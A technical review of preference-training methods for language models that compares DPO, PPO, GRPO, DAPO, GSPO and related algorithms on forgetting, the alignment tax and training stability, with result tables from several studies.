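Developers often collect preferences for different purposes and train on them one after another. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) asked whether later DPO training weakens earlier preferences evenly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two objectives from each of four datasets, in both orders. At the start of the second stage, they reset the reference model to the one produced by the first stage.

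The table tracks the objective the model learned first. The implicit reward gap is β times the average margin relative to the original model. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the trained model favours the preferred response more than the original model did, so 50% means no change.

| Dataset | Order | Reward gap, before and after stage 2 | Accuracy, before and after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
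| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 0.93 → 0.71 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.73 → 0.23 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.05 → 3.78 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.93 → 0.72 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 14.07 → 16.93 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.62 → 1.23 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
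| UltraFeedback | Instructions, then honesty | 8.20 → 15.11 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instructions | 5.33 → 13.11 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

The losses varied across datasets. Harmlessness training removed 69% of the helpfulness gap in HH-RLHF, but the two UltraFeedback objectives reinforced each other. These two objectives overlap so much that training on instructions alone had already brought honesty accuracy to 84.3%, and the second stage was largely more of the same training. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness gap doubled while accuracy fell by 10 points, which means that large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others. Developers who log only the average gap would miss those losses.

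Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether second-stage updates directly opposed the first stage's objective. The gradients of the two objectives were always almost at right angles, so a typical second-stage step should have had little immediate effect on the earlier preference. They suggest that gradual drift or a lack of further training on the old objective may explain the losses. The evidence is limited because they trained only a small set of added weights, used one random seed and took five to eight gradient measurements per run. They also measured only earlier preferences, so the results don't show whether abilities such as mathematics or coding changed.

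### Protecting earlier abilities directly

The loss of general ability after preference training is known as the alignment tax. OpenAI's researchers observed it in 2022 with InstructGPT, whose scores on several public language benchmarks fell during PPO training. They responded by mixing in pretraining data, adding a constant times the average log-probability of pretraining text to an objective that also included the reward and the KL penalty. This reduced the drops in score and worked better than strengthening the KL penalty, probably because the penalty measures drift only on the prompts used for preference training, whereas the added term corrects changes on other kinds of text. The retain loss in the TOFU experiments serves the same purpose. However, this method requires suitable text and extra computation, and developers who adapt somebody else's model may not have its pretraining data.

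A newer approach is to choose preference pairs that cause less forgetting. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) score each pair for risk before DPO begins. A pair counts as risky if the reference model already strongly favours either response, if the two responses differ greatly in length, or if the pair shares much of its vocabulary with general training data. The first criterion helps compensate for the fact that DPO weights all pairs equally at the start of training.

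They tested each criterion by training on groups of pairs with different levels of risk. When they grouped pairs by the reference model's preference, general ability fell by 0.08 points in the lowest-risk group and 0.84 in the fourth, while both groups gained 3.33 points in preference accuracy. Grouping by length gave a similar but less regular pattern. Shared vocabulary did not consistently predict the drop in ability, but pairs that shared less vocabulary tended to teach the preference better. Like Razin and colleagues' removal of pairs with similar responses, this method is applied before training and does not change the loss function.

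### Small steps and large drift

A per-step limit keeps old samples useful and may also reduce forgetting slightly. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found that updates with a larger KL divergence pointed more strongly in the direction that worsened performance on the clothing pictures.

But steps in a consistent direction produce a total KL divergence much larger than the sum of their separate divergences, because for small changes the divergence grows with the square of the distance. Suppose a token starts at a probability of 0.5 and each round raises its logit by 0.02. The first round has a KL divergence of 0.00005 and a probability ratio of 1.01, far inside any usual clip interval. After 50 rounds, the probability is 0.73 and the divergence from the starting policy is 0.12, about 50 times the sum of the separate steps.

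The experiments also suggest that a per-step limit is neither necessary nor sufficient for preserving earlier abilities. Models in Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs lost very little of their earlier ability even though clipping never took effect, while those in Çağatan and colleagues' clipped runs lost a good deal. To prevent forgetting, developers therefore need to test the abilities they want to keep and track the KL divergence from the original model throughout training, even if they reset the reference model.

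## Which methods have proved most stable when compared directly?

No single method has proved most stable. Direct comparisons support the narrower claims that training on old responses needs some limit on policy updates, such as a clip, and that DPO usually works better on newly sampled responses than on a fixed set of pairs. The evidence for ranking newer methods is much weaker, because most of it comes from their developers.

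### What counts as stable

Researchers have called a method stable when its runs don't collapse, when it gives similar results across random seeds, or when it tolerates a range of learning rates and somewhat stale data. Others mean that the KL divergence from the reference model doesn't grow too large, or that quality doesn't decline over long training. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

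Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the Countdown number puzzle with a verifiable reward. Raising the coefficient of GRPO's KL penalty to 0.04 kept the policy closest to the reference, but accuracy was clearly worse than with 0.0075 or 0.01. With PPO, the higher of two learning rates gave higher accuracy but larger fluctuations.

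How stable a method appears also depends on the test. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that continuing to train against a reward model kept improving AlpacaEval results, while scores for following precise instructions and solving mathematics problems fell.

### DPO and PPO on learned rewards

Two studies from 2024 compared DPO with PPO directly. Their models are now old, but the comparisons are still useful because both methods learned from the same preference labels.

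In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HH-RLHF, the dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the model writes new responses, a learned reward model labels them, and the latest policy becomes the reference for the next round. A reward model not used in training scored the results.

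| Method | Reward score |
|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 |
| DPO | 0.611 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 |
| PPO | 0.718 |

Iterative DPO closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO without PPO's clipping. Training on new responses probably explains much of that improvement, although the iterative version also changed who labelled the pairs and updated the reference model.

The judged comparisons were closer. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 chose PPO's answer 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Human judges preferred PPO's answer 45% of the time and DPO's 29%.

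Xu and colleagues also trained models to put safety before helpfulness, using the SafeRLHF dataset. They varied the starting model and removed some of the preference pairs. Helpfulness in the table is relative to a model that the dataset's creators released.

| Setup | DPO: helpfulness | DPO: safe answers | PPO: helpfulness | PPO: safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General supervised model | −4.19 | 55.4% | 1.69 | 99.5% |
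| Supervised model also trained on safe answers | −1.62 | 71.8% | 4.47 | 99.6% |
| Pairs with two unsafe answers removed | 2.46 | 80.8% | 5.88 | 92.6% |
| Pairs with two safe answers also removed | −2.86 | 95.8% | −8.04 | 94.9% |

DPO's safety rate varied by 40 points across these setups, while PPO's varied by 7. But PPO's helpfulness varied about twice as much as DPO's. In the last setup, the remaining pairs trained the reward model only on safety, so refusals always scored well, and the PPO model often refused to answer. PPO was less sensitive to the starting model, but it depended heavily on what its reward model had learned.

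Xu and colleagues explain DPO's weakness using an example with three responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and C a probability of zero, and the only preference pair ranks A above B. DPO's loss is lowest whenever B has a probability of zero, even if A has 0.1 and C has 0.9. PPO's reference penalty rules out that policy, because giving C any probability would make the KL divergence infinite. A real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the penalty discourages such a shift but doesn't rule it out.

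PPO got more tuning than DPO in this study. For DPO, the researchers varied the batch size but kept the learning rate at 0.000001. For PPO, they tested several additions to the algorithm and chose the checkpoints that scored best on validation data. The fixed learning rate may have held DPO back, since early attempts to use DPO had failed at a higher rate and succeeded at a lower one.

In one comparison, doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered PPO's reward score from 0.718 to 0.629 and DPO's from 0.611 to 0.597. DPO was therefore less sensitive to β, its main setting, though it scored lower than PPO at every value tested.

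### A smaller gap on broader tests

Ivison and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on five preference datasets, starting from Tülu 2, a supervised model with 13 billion parameters. They trained PPO's reward models on the same preference pairs that DPO used directly. The table shows average scores across 11 benchmarks, on which the supervised model averaged 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
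| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO in every comparison, by an average of 0.7 points, a difference reported as statistically significant. The choice of data mattered far more. Average scores for models trained with DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

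PPO scored higher than DPO on coding with all five datasets, but its average on truthfulness was 2.5 points lower. Its average lead of 2.3 points on safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers often preferred toxic answers. Training on that data reduced the supervised model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO, so the drop was about half as large with PPO. With the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores differed by less than a point.

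PPO could also fail badly. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO reached 65.8 with a large reward model. When the researchers kept that reward model but replaced some of the training prompts with mathematics and coding prompts, PPO's average fell to 58.9, below the supervised model's 61.3. Its reasoning score dropped from 60.8 to 40.6, and neither PPO's clip nor its reference penalty prevented the decline. The same change lowered the Tülu 2 model's score by only 0.4 points.

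These studies can't isolate the effect of PPO's clip, because PPO also samples new responses and uses a separate reward model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a better way to test the effect of new responses. In semi-online DPO, the model that generates responses receives the trained model's parameters only every *s* steps. Setting *s* to 1 gives fully online DPO, and larger values make the responses staler without changing the loss function. The experiments always used synchronised models for GRPO, so they can't show whether DPO or GRPO works better with old responses.

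In more recent comparisons on learned rewards, including CFPO against clipping and DPPO against GRPO, the newer method did better each time. The developers of the newer methods ran these comparisons.

### PPO needed more than its clip

PPO's good results in Xu and colleagues' study depended on advantage normalisation, a larger batch, and a reference model updated as a moving average of the policy, which the researchers added one after another. The table compares the preference task with two sets of programming problems, where the reward came from running test cases. The APPS column shows the share of introductory problems that at least one of five programs solved, and the CodeContest column shows the share of problems that at least one of 1,000 programs solved. The programming model had 34 billion parameters.

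| Version | HH-RLHF reward | APPS | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| With a larger batch as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

All four PPO versions used clipping, yet the first did much worse than the supervised model on both programming tasks. On the dialogue preference task, the same version achieved nearly all of the final version's gain. Testing only on dialogue would therefore have suggested that the later additions hardly mattered. The experiment introduced them in only one order, so it doesn't show how much each would contribute alone.

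DPO did much worse on code. On CodeContest, with ten submissions allowed per problem, the supervised model solved 15.2%, PPO 22.4%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. After one pass through the data, the DPO model wrote meaningless code. Its training pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, so the labels were reliable, but the model had not written the programs itself.

The distance between the model and the data seems to have mattered a great deal. On APPS, a 13-billion-parameter model that went straight from pretraining to DPO solved 0.24% of problems, while one that first had supervised training on similar code solved 12.8%. The corresponding figures for PPO were 13.8% and 15.1%. At 7 billion parameters, however, PPO scored slightly below the supervised model at every level of difficulty.

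### PPO, GRPO and DAPO on one small model

Lian trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with all three algorithms on Countdown, then tested it on other kinds of reasoning.

| Test | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO, without filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

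DAPO scored highest or tied for highest on all four tests, but the scores have no error bars, and the methods are within a point of each other on two of them. DAPO differs from GRPO in several ways, including a loss that weights every token equally regardless of response length, so it's unclear from the scores which change helped.

Lian's parameter sweeps are more informative about stability. Groups of four responses gave better accuracy than groups of two, and groups of eight added little. Models trained with smaller groups also drifted further from the reference model, as expected when each advantage is based on fewer scores. DAPO performed poorly with groups of two and no KL penalty, and its gradients were much larger than those in the other runs. The penalty may therefore still be useful for small groups, even if larger groups can do without it.

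An entropy bonus made PPO drift further, increased the share of tokens removed by clipping, and lowered accuracy. The run lasted only 520 steps, so it doesn't rule out a benefit in longer training, where entropy collapse has more time to develop.

The best DAPO version left out dynamic sampling, which filters out tied groups. With the filter on, each step took over 25% longer, and accuracy stopped improving after about step 75. Lian suggests that the filter can remove the correct answers, so that training reinforces the least bad of those that remain. That explanation is doubtful, because DAPO's filter is meant to keep only groups that contain at least one correct answer. The result may still be right for this task, but it comes from one small model and one puzzle.

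### Clipping without importance weights

GRPO uses the importance ratio both to weight each token's gradient and to determine when to clip it. Yao and colleagues tested these uses separately. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with a verifiable reward and eight responses per problem. They removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, then the importance weights, and finally the clip.

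| Importance weights | Clip interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.8 to 1.2 | Nearly the same as GRPO |
| No | 0.8 to 1.2 | Nearly the same as GRPO |
| No | 0.4 to 3.0 | Faster, and stable except on fixed data |
| No | None | Collapse |

The experiments controlled the staleness of training responses by changing how often the generating model received new parameters and how long its responses were held before training. With both delays combined, responses were between 8 and 23 gradient steps old. The fixed-data setting used only responses from the initial model.

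The weights' small effect is not very surprising, since inside an interval of 0.8 to 1.2 they change a token's gradient by at most 20%. They matter more for tokens that have moved far in the wrong direction, which the clip doesn't affect. Both versions performed about equally well, so large weights on these tokens were probably not an important source of instability here. Liu and Chen's explanation that a few extreme ratios cause GRPO's problems therefore doesn't seem to apply to this model.

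The table doesn't include a version with weights but no clip. Such a version collapsed in the DPPO developers' own tests. However, Jin and colleagues removed GRPO's clip without causing instability in a run with few off-policy updates. These results suggest that the clip becomes necessary as samples get older.

An example from Yao and colleagues shows why. Three actions have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and an old policy chose them with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, for an average reward of 0.58. If training keeps using that policy's samples without weights or a clip, each step changes an action's logit in proportion to its old probability times the difference between its reward and the average. With a learning rate of 1, the second action's logit rises by 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132 per step and the third's by only 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042. If the logits start equal, the second action is about 8,000 times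 as likely as the third after 100 steps, although the third has the highest reward. Further training on the old data never reverses this preference, but a limit on the update at least stops it from growing indefinitely.

A wider clip interval seems to help in itself, not only by allowing larger steps. To check this, the researchers kept the usual interval and raised the learning rate to 2, 5 and 10 times its original value. None of these runs matched the results with the wider interval.

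Yao and colleagues also tested a two-sided clip, which removes the gradient of every token outside the interval, including gradients that would bring the token back. These runs improved quickly at first but tended to collapse later. Restoring the corrective gradients for tokens with ratios below 0.4 or above 3.0 reduced the problem. ABC-GRPO uses almost the same rule as the two-sided clip, yet it beat GRPO in Liu and Chen's experiments, possibly because they made four optimiser passes per batch, which kept the samples fresher, so fewer tokens had moved far enough to need correcting.

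Another experiment tested GSPO, which clips whole responses, without its importance weights, using a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and a verifiable mathematics reward. The training curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped. This was nearly certain in advance, since the clip interval of 0.9994 to 1.0008 keeps most weights within a tenth of a percent of 1. The preliminary result shows that GSPO doesn't need its weights, but it doesn't explain why GSPO is more stable than GRPO, because the experiment compared only the two GSPO versions.

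Limiting the influence of bad answers may be an alternative to a wider clip. One version of this approach randomly discarded the surplus incorrect answers when a group had more incorrect answers than correct ones. Another kept all the answers but gave more weight to those with higher advantages. Both did about as well as the wide clip on GSM8K. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the weighted version also reached a higher training reward than GRPO at a similar KL divergence from the starting model.

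### The mechanisms side by side

The next table lists the most direct evidence for each mechanism, including results from earlier sections. Results in different rows aren't comparable because the models and tasks differ.

| Mechanism | What it bounds | Failure it guards against | Failure it leaves open | Best direct evidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token clip (PPO, GRPO) | How far a sampled token's ratio is pushed | Collapse on stale samples | Changes in unsampled tokens, drift | Collapse without it, in Yao and colleagues' tests | Verifiable |
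| Response clip (GSPO) | Average log-ratio over a response | Noisy token ratios when experts switch | Token changes that cancel out | 76.4% against 71.5% for GRPO on a mixture-of-experts model | Verifiable |
| Divergence mask (DPPO) | Estimated probability mass moved | Large shifts in common tokens | Drift, exploitation of the reward | Higher final scores than GRPO in five setups | Verifiable |
| Smooth ratio penalty (CFPO) | Target ratio for each sampled token | Overshooting | Very large gradients on rare tokens | 55.6% against 47.0% for clipping on precise instructions | Preference |
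| Advantage normalisation (GRPO) | Size of each advantage | Dependence on the reward's scale | Stale samples, amplified near-ties | 76.3% correct tool-call format, against 0% without division | Verifiable |
| Saturating loss (DPO) | Gradient weight of each pair | Continued strong pushing on learned pairs | Both responses becoming less likely | Degenerate outputs without the fading weight | Preference |
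| Regression (REBEL) | Target gap between two log-ratios | Overshooting | Reward errors, drift over rounds | 70.2% against 67.4% for PPO, with slightly more drift | Preference |
| Reference penalty | Drift, softly | Exploitation of a faulty reward | Large single steps | Reward of 0.720 with it and 0.705 without, in Xu and colleagues' PPO runs | Preference |

The evidence for the reference penalty is weaker than its wide use suggests. The 0.015 difference comes from the best of three penalty strengths, and runs without a penalty still scored far above the supervised model.

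### How far to trust the rankings

Developers usually know their own method better than its rivals, and small differences in effort can decide a comparison. CISPO did worse than GRPO in Mei and colleagues' tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but in DPPO's larger runs, CISPO collapsed in one setup and GRPO in another. PPO's failures against APA came at least partly from an adaptive penalty that another team might not have used. It is fairer to train many models with each method and compare the best trade-offs, as Shenfeld and colleagues did for forgetting. This takes far more computation, which is probably why few teams do it.

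Most studies also use too few seeds to measure the differences they report. Yang and colleagues' mathematics runs had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. With that much variation and three runs per method, two methods would need to differ by about 3.6 points to meet the usual standard of statistical significance. Many published gaps are smaller. Collapse is even harder to measure because it may not happen in every run. If a method collapses in one run out of five, there is about a 50% chance that none of three runs will collapse.

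Experiments vary just as widely in staleness. Some take one gradient step per batch, while others reuse a batch 16 times or train on responses more than 20 steps old. A clip does almost nothing when there is one step per batch, but it may prevent collapse when the responses are that old. Two papers that each test a single degree of staleness can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same clip and both be right. Tests at several degrees of staleness, like those of Yao and colleagues, are more useful than another comparison at the default settings.

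Evidence on preference training is especially limited for large models. Most direct comparisons with learned rewards used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, while most experiments on 30-billion-parameter models used verifiable rewards. Larger models may train stably at different learning rates, and mixture-of-experts models have routing problems that small dense models lack.

Three rankings hold up reasonably well despite these doubts:

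- With stale or heavily reused samples, methods that limit the update are more stable than methods that don't. Separate teams have found this, though only with verifiable rewards.
- PPO is less likely than DPO to fail when the preference pairs come from a very different model. When the data suit the model, PPO's advantage is small and doesn't extend to every skill.
- GSPO is more stable than GRPO on mixture-of-experts models with verifiable rewards. The developers of RSPO, a competing method, found this as well as GSPO's own developers.

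The stability ranking of PPO, GRPO and DAPO is still uncertain, and so is that of DPPO, CFPO and the regression methods. A proper test would require an independent team to tune each method equally, repeat the runs, and include a learned reward.
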